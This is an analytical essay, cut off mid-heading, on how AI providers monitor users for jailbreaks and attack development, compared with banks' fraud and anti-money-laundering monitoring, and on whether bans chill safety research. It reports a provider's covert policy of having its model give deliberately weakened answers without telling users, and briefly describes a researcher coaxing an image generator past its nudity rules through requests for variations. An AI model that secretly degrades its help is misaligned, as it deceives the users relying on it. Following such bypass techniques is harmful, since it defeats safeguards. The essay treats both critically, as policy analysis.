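Providers have a reason to be vague about why they banned an account. Suppose an attacker sends 31 prompts and the provider tells him that it banned him for three of them. He then knows that the other 28 were not flagged and can base his next attempt on those. But an innocent user needs the same details to show that her flagged prompts came from a coursework exercise.

A provider can go further and hide its intervention from the user. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic told users if it switched a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened help with advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03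 percent of traffic, and argued that the restriction would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

Researchers and developers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologized, said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

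Anthropic had aimed the hidden limits at AI development rather than jailbreaks, but the same method could hinder someone developing an attack. Someone who sees a refusal knows to change his wording, but if he receives a plausible but useless answer, he may think he has succeeded and waste weeks on it. This would work best where answers are hard to check, as in chemistry. A criminal who asks for malware can run the program and find out in minutes that it fails.

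Secretly degrading the answers given to flagged accounts harms honest users who are flagged by mistake, and that harm is hard to contain. A programmer who receives deliberately bad code will probably blame herself or the model's limitations, and may build other work on the code. Because she doesn't know she was flagged, she can't appeal, and the provider can't learn of its mistake from her. Even a very low error rate would leave customers wondering whether a poor answer was deliberate. Secret degradation is therefore hard to justify as a general response to suspicion, though a provider might defend using it on a specific account it already had strong evidence against.

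Watching an account without telling the user is easier to defend because she still gets the service she paid for. A provider may want to watch a suspicious account for several days to find connected accounts before banning them all. But an attacker can do harm in the meantime, and a provider that watches indefinitely never has to justify its suspicion.

A provider can usually explain its action while withholding the exact prompts, scores and thresholds. It can tell a user that it acted because it suspected malware development between two dates, and whether the evidence came from her prompts, payment details or a link to another account. An attacker would learn little from this, because he already knows what he was doing and has seen most of the refusals. If a user disputes the decision, a reviewer with the transcripts could ask her to explain a particular project without disclosing how the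 classifier scored it.

### Reports to the police

OpenAI reports a user to the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" that the user will hurt someone else. It applies the criteria flexibly, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method and a time. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not reveal which countries received the reports, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates for referrals.

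A report can have serious consequences well before a court decides anything. OpenAI cited the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over what the farmer had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. Jailbreak researchers have reason to worry about such omissions, because an alarming prompt may make sense only alongside the rest of an experiment.

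Anthropic also reports some threats voluntarily. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within about six weeks. In San Francisco, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by early September. In Florida, a woman wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, but prosecutors now have a felony case against her. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who decides to report a threat, how quickly, or by what threshold, though he does not argue that it should have kept quiet.

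All these cases involve threats of violence, and a person who only tests jailbreaks would rarely meet OpenAI's criteria. The student asks for ransomware but does not name a hospital or express a wish to attack one. OpenAI would more plausibly report a user who combined a working jailbreak with a named target.

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. Anthropic submitted 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. More than four fifths came from comparing uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known images. Federal law imposes no similar general duty to report a user who is planning another crime, and no duty to report a jailbreak attempt. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to notify authorities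 if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Anthropic treats certain features of Claude as covered by the act, though it is less clear how far the act applies to an ordinary private chat.

US authorities may also ask a provider to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek permission to see it, according to Anthropic's report on government requests. Such a request can cover more data when conversations have been flagged, because Anthropic may keep those conversations much longer than others.

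### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A provider can therefore usually monitor its service to enforce its own rules, and report what it finds, without a warrant. But the amendment still applies when the government gets a company to search on its behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests carried out by railroads. Federal rules allowed the tests but did not require them, yet the government had encouraged them and wanted to share in the results.

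Courts have generally held that the duty to report child abuse material does not by itself make a provider the government's agent, because the provider chooses whether to search. A law that required AI companies to search everyone's chats for attack development would be more likely to make them government agents. If a court treated the monitoring as a government search, prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence against attackers. An informal police request to keep watching a particular user could raise the same problem.

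It can also matter whether an employee looked at the material before the company reported it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened them. A federal appeals court in California ruled that a government agent needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had ruled the opposite way in a similar case the year before. These cases concern files rather than chats, but they give AI providers a legal reason, as well as an ethical one, to have a person read a conversation before sending it to the police.

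### What a fair process would need

A provider should tell users when it has restricted them, and why, at the level of detail described above. It could delay the notice while it investigates a network of accounts or if the police ask it to, but the delay should have an end date. Europe's Digital Services Act is a legal model for this. It requires hosting services to give a specific reason when they suspend an account for breaking their terms, and to disclose whether they used automated detection. Online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not let software alone decide them.

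A provider could realistically have a person review every appeal, even if reviewing every ban may be unrealistic. If each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in six months took ten minutes, reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 74 full-time reviewers. Checking all 11.4 million bans beforehand would take more than 2,000 reviewers. A provider could still require a person to approve a ban on a long-standing paying customer, or a ban based only on a link to another account. Long-standing customers have more to lose, and an account with years of ordinary activity is less likely to be fake.

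Providers need a deadline for deciding appeals because a correct decision can come too late to be useful. If a student gets her account back after four months, her project may have already ended. A provider could, for example, promise a decision within a week and restore limited access if it misses that date, unless it has evidence of a serious threat. In the meantime, users should be able to download their work unless the files are dangerous.

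Providers should also measure mistakes among people who never appeal. Every six months, they could have reviewers who had no part in the original decisions check 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If the reviewers found 30 mistakes, the provider could estimate that between about 2 and 4 percent of its bans were wrong. At 3 percent, about 342,000 of the accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have been banned wrongly, eight times as many as it restored on appeal. Publishing the results separately for cyber abuse, jailbreaking and linked accounts would show which kinds of flag should lead to a ban and which only to a warning.

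## What banks' fraud monitoring shows

Banks have restricted accounts on suspicion for much longer than AI companies have, so their experience is an obvious place to look for guidance. "Fraud monitoring" at a bank can mean either card-fraud detection, which protects a customer from a thief who is using her card, or anti-money-laundering monitoring, which searches for customers who are themselves hiding the proceeds of crime. An AI provider looking for attack development is more like a bank looking for money launderers, and banks learn from their mistakes much more slowly there than in card fraud.

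### How a bank checks a card payment

Suppose the doctoral student is at a conference in a city she has never visited and tries to buy a $900 laptop. The shop's terminal sends the request through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued her card. The bank receives the amount, the type of shop, the place and the time, and compares them with her earlier purchases. It also checks how quickly one payment follows another, because thieves tend to spend quickly, before the owner notices.

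A statistical model turns these data into a score in a fraction of a second. Engineers trained the model on many past payments known to be genuine or fraudulent. The bank approves a payment with a low score and may decline one with a very high score. If the score falls in between, the bank can text the student to ask whether she is making the purchase. Employees review only a small share of payments, for example when a customer calls to complain.

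The bank usually finds out fairly soon whether it was right. If the student replies that the purchase is hers, the alert was false. If the bank approved a thief's payment, she will probably notice it on her statement, and US law generally gives her 60 days to dispute it. Engineers can use her reply or dispute as a label to train the next version of the model. Some labels are wrong because some customers dispute purchases they really made. A bank that declines a payment without asking the customer may never learn whether it was genuine, so some payment companies let a small random sample of suspicious payments through and see how many customers complain.

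Even so, fraud is rare. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the payments company Worldline published a widely used dataset of 284,807 card payments that Europeans made over two days in 2013. Only 492 were fraudulent, about one in 580. But a large bank handles so many payments that it still confirms thousands of frauds, and it knows roughly how many dollars each mistake cost. It can therefore use measured losses to set its threshold, which an AI provider cannot do.

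The text message works because the bank is asking the victim. It fails when a swindler has persuaded a customer to make the payment herself, because she will confirm it. An AI provider could use the same kind of message against a thief with a stolen API key, by asking the key's owner about a sudden burst of strange requests. The message would not help if the key's owner were the criminal requesting ransomware, because he could simply confirm the requests.

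### How a bank looks for money laundering

US banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. They must also report suspicious transactions, generally of $5,000 or more. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that stores them for police and other agencies to search.

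Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday. He may be splitting up his money to avoid the cash report, and doing that is itself a crime. His bank has months of his transactions, a copy of his identity document and a description of his business. Its software can produce an alert by scoring him with a statistical model or by applying a simple rule, such as three cash deposits just under $10,000 in a month.

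An analyst then compares the deposits with the restaurant's usual takings and closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. The investigator can ask the owner where the money came from, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as an insurance policy that covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises. If the investigator still finds the deposits suspicious, the bank normally has 30 days from detecting them to file a suspicious activity report. It can then leave the account open, restrict it or close it.

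The bank may never learn whether its suspicion was correct. No victim complains to the bank, and a detective may read the report two years later or not at all. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticized this lack of feedback for years. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, a 2019 review, found that the Treasury and some police agencies measured how useful the reports were but did not regularly share the results with banks. In 2022 GAO found that FinCEN itself received "limited data" from law enforcement, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog*. In 2024 GAO was still recommending that the Justice Department find a way to collect government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations.

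### How many reports prove useful

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million cash reports. British firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Banks sent about 85 percent of these, based on counts in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

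Official figures on how many alerts lead to a report are scarcer. The closest come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, which asks firms how many suspicions reached their money-laundering officers and how many of those they passed to the National Crime Agency. In the first of six reporting periods the FCA released, firms passed on 469,190 of 924,014 suspicions, or 51 percent. In the last, they passed on 620,872 of 1,684,712, or 37 percent. These figures probably leave out many software alerts that an analyst dismissed at once, so the share of all alerts that lead to a report is likely lower.

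An American industry survey supports the same conclusion. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, reported in 2018 that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. The group wants lighter rules, so it has an interest in making the system look wasteful. The 4 percent figure also excludes cases in which a detective finds a report in FinCEN's database and never contacts the bank.

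FinCEN's figures look much more favorable, partly because they start from investigations instead of reports. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent had a main suspect who already appeared in at least one bank filing, but only 11.7 percent began with such a filing. Neither percentage measures the share of reports that anyone used. FinCEN also lists how many suspicious activity reports named the FBI's suspects in five of its programs, and these counts total about 20,000, or 0.4 percent of the reports filed that year. The share that helped someone must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies search the database and a report can be useful years later.

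According to the UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*, suspicious activity reports helped deny suspects £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, 36 percent of the value of all assets denied. A small number of reports could account for most of that sum, so many of the others may have been useless.

GAO could measure use more directly for the automatic cash reports. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 through 2023. Suspicious activity reports are probably more useful because they contain an investigator's reasons for concern, so the 5.4 percent figure should not be used to estimate how often they are accessed.

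### Why banks report too much

Under US law, a customer generally cannot win damages from a bank for reporting a suspicion about her, or for not telling her about the report, even if she did nothing wrong. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to be protected.

A bank that reports too little has no comparable protection. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, a record for a broker-dealer according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN does not impose such fines for a single missed report, but an employee deciding about one customer has little reason to risk not reporting. In Britain, an employee of a regulated firm who fails to report a suspicion can go to prison.

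The formula for choosing a threshold, p > F / (F + M), illustrates how strongly these incentives favor reporting. Suppose an unnecessary report costs a bank $200 in staff time, while a missed one costs it an average of $100,000 in expected penalties. With these invented figures, the bank should report any customer who has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being guilty. The threshold would rise to about 2 percent if the bank also had to count $2,000 of harm to an innocent customer, but it can ignore that harm because the law shields it from the customer's claims.

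In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models a bank that knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious. The bank's reports are useful because they identify those transactions. If the fines for failing to report are too high, the bank reports everything, and the reports no longer distinguish the guilty from the innocent. Takáts suggests lower fines, and even fees for filing reports, so that the bank bears some of the cost of unnecessary reports.

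Banks seem to file many reports that add little. A former tax investigator writes in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that many of the reports he saw were based largely on cash activity and transactions above a threshold. The problem is more extreme for cannabis businesses, which US banks report because federal law prohibits them even where state law allows them. About 80 percent of those reports record only that the customer sells cannabis, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Raising the dollar threshold would help only a little. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling it would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21 percent in 2018.

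Secrecy makes needless reports harder to correct. Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have been reported. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that a disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. These are good reasons for secrecy when the suspect belongs to a drug cartel, but a customer who has done nothing wrong cannot challenge a report he does not know about, so the bank does not hear from the person most likely to point out its mistake.

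The ban on disclosure is narrower than some banks feared. Banks may discuss the underlying transactions, ask where money came from, and tell a customer they are closing her account over suspected fraud, as long as they do not reveal the report itself.

US regulators are also trying to weaken the incentive to report everything. Rules they proposed in April and July 2026 would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. The rules were still proposals in late October.

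### Accounts closed without explanation

A customer who keeps setting off alerts takes up a bank's staff time and may draw questions from its examiners. If he brings in only $100 of profit a year, closing his account is cheaper than investigating him again. People call such closures "debanking", particularly when the bank gives no reason or appears to have closed the account because of the customer's politics.

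British banks reported to the FCA that they ended 45,091 customer relationships mainly because of financial crime in 2016–17, and 408,218 in 2023–24. The first figure may be too low, because banks were still setting up their systems, and many of the later closures presumably affected real criminals. *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026) gives a newer total of 453,230. The FCA does not count mistaken closures separately, so these totals don't show how much of the ninefold rise reflects more crime and how much reflects more caution.

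Banks' explanations can be very vague. The reasons the FCA found in a 2024 follow-up study included "non-specific financial crime concerns", according to Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures*. Britain has since changed the law. To end a payment account contract made since late April 2026, a bank must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation. The exceptions include suspected serious crime, so customers whom a bank suspects of laundering money may gain the least.

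In the United States, President Trump ordered regulators in August 2025 to investigate politically motivated debanking. In 2026, three regulators adopted rules that forbid their own officials from pushing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, or solely over a lawful but politically disfavored business. The rules do not entitle customers to an explanation when a bank closes their account. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) objects that the September statement also leaves explanations to each bank's discretion.

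*Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes a review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents from nine large banks. It found that Capital One had turned away abortion-rights organizations and a gun-rights group. It also found that JPMorgan Chase had repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer, and that employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics. The OCC concluded that the banks "largely lacked clear and measurable standards" for judging risks to their reputations, and warned that a bank could use money-laundering rules as a "pretext" for rejecting someone it disliked.

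The OCC was not a neutral investigator, since its preliminary findings (OCC, 2025) described its task as removing mechanisms "used to weaponize finance". It could not establish how common political debanking was, and some of its cases did not end in a refusal for political reasons. But the examples include customers on both sides of American politics, and the altered records are hard to explain as ordinary caution.

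Political pressure can also cause closures. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost accounts in recent months. Experts attributed the closures to the administration's immigration policies. Banks may have been responding to one set of government demands while regulators investigated them for complying with another. AI providers could face the same difficulty if officials pressed them to watch particular groups of users.

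### How AI providers compare

| | Card fraud | Money laundering | Attack development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the offence | Clear: the cardholder did not agree to the payment | Unclear: an ordinary transfer may carry criminal money | The attempt to beat safeguards is often clear, but its purpose is not |
| Base rate | About 1 payment in 580 in the Brussels data | Unknown | Unknown, probably very low |
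| Feedback on errors | Customers' replies and disputes, often within weeks | Very little | Little, apart from appeals |
| Cost of a false alarm | Usually a delayed or lost purchase | An unseen report, and sometimes the loss of a bank account | Anything from one refusal to a lost account and lost research |
| Identity checks | The law requires them | The law requires them | They vary by provider and product |
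| Regulator | Banking and consumer regulators | FinCEN and bank examiners | None that routinely examines the monitoring |
| Appeal | A text or phone call often settles it | No chance to contest a secret report, though customers can complain about a closure | The provider usually reviews its own decision |

Card fraud differs from attack development mainly in that a stolen card has an owner who complains. The bank learns what happened from her complaint and can use it to label the transaction for its fraud model. FinCEN's program for recovering stolen money also depends on victims coming forward. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million to the program, and its partners froze half of that. When someone develops a jailbreak, there is usually no victim yet. If he later uses it against a hospital, the hospital may never find out which AI model he used.

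An AI provider can often tell from the transcript whether a user got past its safeguards. A bank looking for money launderers lacks this advantage, because it cannot tell from a transfer whether the money came from drugs. The provider can therefore label successful jailbreaks fairly reliably, but it still cannot label whether the user meant to harm anyone, which is what matters for a ban.

That missing label is a bigger problem for AI providers than for banks, because good-faith jailbreak researchers imitate attackers as a normal part of their work. Very few people launder money, or pretend to, in order to help a bank improve its controls. One exception is *Global Shell Games* (2014), for which the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to hide their identities. Some of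 the invented customers looked like corrupt officials or financiers of terrorism. But a bank meets such researchers so rarely that it can treat the imitation of a crime as grounds for suspicion without doing much damage to research.

### What AI providers could borrow

Card issuers' graduated checks are worth copying. An AI provider can ask a user for more information before banning them, as a card issuer does before blocking a card. Since the user may be the culprit, the provider should ask for something it can verify. An investigator at a bank might ask the restaurant owner for his insurance policy, and a provider could ask the student for her research plan and her supervisor's name. A criminal could fake these details, but would have to do so again for every new account. The provider would still need to restrict an account immediately if waiting for an answer could allow serious harm.

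AI providers could also share more information with one another. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered financial institutions that exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 had registered by fiscal 2025, but only about 65,000 of that year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned such an exchange. *FinCEN Says Banks May Exchange Fraud Alerts In 'Real Time'* (Hill, 2026) describes new guidance that encourages financial institutions to share more information, and to share it faster. AI companies would probably want similar legal protection before exchanging much information about individual users.

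Sharing would help most against attackers who open accounts with several providers, but it could also spread a mistake. If OpenAI wrongly labeled the student a criminal and Anthropic and Google copied the label, she could lose access to all three companies' models. Providers should share evidence, such as a jailbreak technique or a fraudulent payment method, and each should decide for itself what to do about the account. A provider that reverses a ban should also send the others a correction.

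The third practice worth borrowing is the independent audit. US law requires most financial institutions to have someone independent test their anti-money-laundering programs. Banks also commonly examine transactions just below the alert threshold to see what their software is missing. An auditor of an AI provider could likewise examine accounts just below the threshold for review, and could run authorized test attacks to see how soon the monitor detected them.

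The audits should examine wrongful bans as closely as missed attacks. The OCC still found vague standards after years of required testing, perhaps because banks had more to fear from missing a launderer than from rejecting an innocent customer. The altered records at JPMorgan Chase are also a reason to give auditors logs that employees cannot edit.

AI providers cannot learn to detect attackers the way card issuers learn to detect fraud, because that method depends on victims' complaints. If a provider used its own past bans as labels instead, and some of those bans had hit researchers by mistake, the next model would learn to classify people who test safeguards carefully as attackers and would flag more of them. The provider's monitoring would then appear to be getting more accurate, because the new model would agree with the old decisions. To avoid this, the provider would need labels from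 investigations that looked beyond the prompts. Letting a random sample of suspicious users continue, as payment companies do, would be reckless where users might be developing weapons, and in other cases it would seldom reveal what they intended.

Lawmakers should be especially wary of copying the duty to file secret reports. Suppose a law fined AI companies for failing to report attack development, protected them from lawsuits over mistaken reports, and forbade them to tell the user. A provider's safest course would be to report the student every time she ran her experiments. The police would receive thousands of reports about people like her, and she would have no chance to explain her work.

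## Whether monitoring deters independent safety research

No law today requires AI companies to report the student, but she knows that her prompts break most usage policies and that her provider looks for accounts like hers. The provider may ban her halfway through the project, or fear of a ban may keep her from starting. She may go ahead but replace ransomware with a request less likely to attract attention. Or she may run her tests on an open-weight model, where nobody can ban her.

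Each of these would leave different evidence, and each could have causes other than monitoring.

| What happens | Evidence that would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban ends a project | A confirmed ban and the provider's reason for it | The provider reacted to bad publicity or a complaint |
| Fear of a ban prevents a project | Abandoned plans, or less research after monitoring increases | Lack of money, time or interest |
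| Researchers choose tamer questions | Milder test requests on monitored services than on downloaded models | Ethics rules, or worry about publishing dangerous material |
| Researchers move to open-weight models | Researchers who switch because of monitoring | Refusals, price, or the need to see inside the model |

### Projects ended by a ban

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that they knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney, which had done so most often. Longpre and colleagues gave no total number of suspensions and withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity.

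Their information came from their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, which they acknowledged left out people who had decided against safety research or lacked access to the models. They were also campaigning for a safe harbor, which gave them a reason to look for suspensions. Their account is good evidence that suspensions had happened at several companies by early 2024, but it doesn't show how many researchers were affected.

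The case Longpre and colleagues describe most fully is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper. He found that Midjourney would produce images nearly identical to copyrighted ones in response to simple prompts. Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting results. According to the paper, replacing an account was not easy because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

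In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, trust and safety researcher Tim Boucher describes finding that a major image generator, which he does not name, would produce nude images against its own rules if a user asked for something like a "beach party" and then requested variations. The company had no bug bounty program and no private channel for reporting the flaw, so he published it. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it, and the company suspended Boucher without an explanation or a chance to appeal. A second journalist then found that the flaw was still there.

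Boucher later wanted to check whether the company had fixed it, but gave up because he had learned that opening a second account to get around the suspension might expose him to a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law against circumventing technical protections. He also became "extremely reluctant" to do similar tests on other platforms. He had a reason to stress the harm, since he was writing in support of a legal exemption that the US Copyright Office later declined to grant, but he does describe a specific test that he abandoned.

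Southen and Boucher both lost their accounts after their findings became public. Midjourney's monitoring might have flagged Southen's prompts, or an employee might have seen his posts. In Boucher's case, the timing suggests the company reacted to the news article. A company can ban its critics without monitoring anyone's prompts, so limiting monitoring might not have helped either man.

In a more recent case, OpenAI took 11 days to restore the account of log4j, the user it had banned during the reverse-engineering dispute. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. Because OpenAI confirmed the mistake, this is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. But log4j was taking apart a television, not testing a model's safeguards, and 11 days is a short interruption for most research projects.

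Legal threats against security researchers are easier to trace than AI account bans, because outsiders can check court records, while a ban usually leaves only an email in one person's inbox. The public list *Research Threats* includes a programmer whom a court fined 3,000 euros after he found a vulnerability in a company's software, and a researcher whom a city took to court after a ransomware group attacked the city. A similar public list of bans, with the provider's reply to each, would help show how often bans end research.

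### Projects that never start

Fear of a ban can stop a project even if the ban would never have happened. Suppose the student values her jailbreak study at ten weeks of work, while losing her account would set her back 50 weeks because her other projects depend on it. The study is worth the risk only if she thinks the chance of a ban is below 20 percent. The real chance might be 2 percent, but she has no way to find out.

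Longpre and colleagues report that in 2024 many researchers were hesitant to red team OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax". A strict rule that a company seldom enforces can deter cautious researchers but have little effect on criminals who don't mind losing their accounts. Providers could reduce researchers' fear of being banned, without monitoring less, by publishing how often they ban people for testing.

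Research that nobody did is hard to measure. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, collects objections from legal scholars who doubt that anyone can measure such deterrence reliably. One of them, Daniel Solove, points out that the main evidence is often a person's own statement that she was deterred, and that accepting such statements at face value would let anyone claim deterrence. Researchers can still ask many people the same questions, or look for changes in their behavior.

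*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of security researchers about legal threats. The team invited 1,369 people from public mailing lists about software vulnerabilities, and 110 completed enough of the survey to be counted. About half had feared legal action over their work. Of those, 53 percent, or about a quarter of all respondents, said the fear had made them drop or change a project. Twenty-two percent had received a legal threat, but only two people had been defendants in court.

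In the survey, 38 percent of respondents also agreed that legal concerns had made them decide not to study a target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other obstacles, such as a lack of data or computing power. This comparison is useful because people who complain about every obstacle would have agreed with all of the statements.

The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. If nobody who ignored the invitation had ever changed a project out of fear, the true share would be about 2 percent instead of a quarter. The invitation mentioned "challenges faced by security vulnerability researchers", which may have attracted people with a grievance. But people who had left the field because of a threat were probably no longer on the mailing lists. Some answers were also inconsistent. A quarter of those who said they had never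 feared legal action agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers ask permission first, as AI providers tell them to. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking to test one product from each. The team excluded companies that might never have received the request and exchanges that it broke off, which left 53 companies. The academics got permission from 13 of 33, and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. Most of the companies that agreed set conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published report.

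Three other researchers had agreed to take part in this experiment but withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from the companies. So even asking for permission can seem risky to researchers who depend on a company's goodwill.

For a newer, more detailed study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents. They also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, a summary of the findings by Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), describes abandoned projects and entire topics that researchers avoided. Some researchers kept the flaws they had found to themselves. One of them says they refused a stranger's offer of a large sum for their collection of undisclosed flaws.

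The interviewees mentioned contracts as a source of legal risk more often than any anti-hacking law, because their work often involved breaking a system's terms of service. AI researchers are also subject to terms of service. But Park and Thomas chose people who had already run into legal risks, so their interviews can explain how fear changes research but not how often it does. Neither they nor Gamero-Garrido and colleagues set out to study bans from AI services.

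A lawsuit is much worse than a ban because a researcher can lose her savings, and under some laws she may also face prosecution. Fear of a lawsuit might therefore deter more people. But a company needs a lawyer to threaten a researcher, whereas it can ban thousands of accounts automatically. A ban can also come earlier in a project. Someone who has bought a router can usually finish testing it before the manufacturer hears about the work, but an AI provider can lock a researcher out on the second day of testing.

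Based on studies of legal threats, some researchers probably avoid jailbreak projects for fear of losing their accounts. These studies do not show what percentage of AI researchers do so, and they do not separate the fear of being watched from the fear of the rule itself.

### What people do when they learn that someone is watching

Two studies of ordinary internet users come closer to measuring the effect of surveillance. Both examine what users did after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much of the internet the agency monitored.

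The Washington Times (2016) reports that Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, including "car bomb" and "Taliban". He used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a measurement before and after an event. If people were afraid to read about terrorism, traffic should have dropped in June 2013 and perhaps stayed below its old trend.

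Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped by nearly 30 percent after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), Citizen Lab's summary of a study by Jonathon Penney, who was a fellow there. The drop was larger for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. Penney also found a change in the longer-term trend, which suggests that the effect lasted more than a few weeks.

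Penney's design shows well when traffic changed, but less well why. News about a war can send millions of people to articles on terrorism, and traffic can fall in a quiet period. Penney examined the effect of such events and compared the articles with other groups of pages, which makes coincidence less likely. But traffic counts cannot show whether a particular reader was afraid, lost interest or read about the subject elsewhere.

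The economist Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews, of the nonprofit Digital Fourth, studied Google search data on 282 terms in 11 countries, according to their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library. Other people rated how sensitive each term was. After the surveillance revelations, users searched less for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the US government. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports a drop of about 5 percent.

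The researchers took some of their search terms from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, as Priceonomics explains. Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", although users abroad did, so a general loss of interest in Google is a less likely explanation for the American results. Tucker had also seen reasons to expect no effect. In a note that Wittes (2014) published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, she acknowledged that many people might not have cared about the revelations.

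A drop in Google searches might also mean that some people switched to another search engine. Similarly, a drop in jailbreak tests on Claude might mean that researchers moved to another model and continued their research there.

The student might be harder to deter than Wikipedia's readers. State surveillance can lead to prison, while a provider can usually only close her account. She would also have to give up her thesis, whereas a casual reader gives up very little by skipping an article about car bombs. But she might also be easier to deter, because she is knowingly breaking a contract on a service that uses software to find people who do so. Wikipedia's readers were doing nothing wrong and had little reason to think that anyone would act against them.

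The two studies therefore make it plausible that monitoring deters people even when it never leads to punishment. They do not provide a number that applies to AI researchers, because the same revelations reduced one activity by about 5 percent and another by nearly 30 percent, and doctoral students who test safeguards differ from both groups studied.

### Tamer questions

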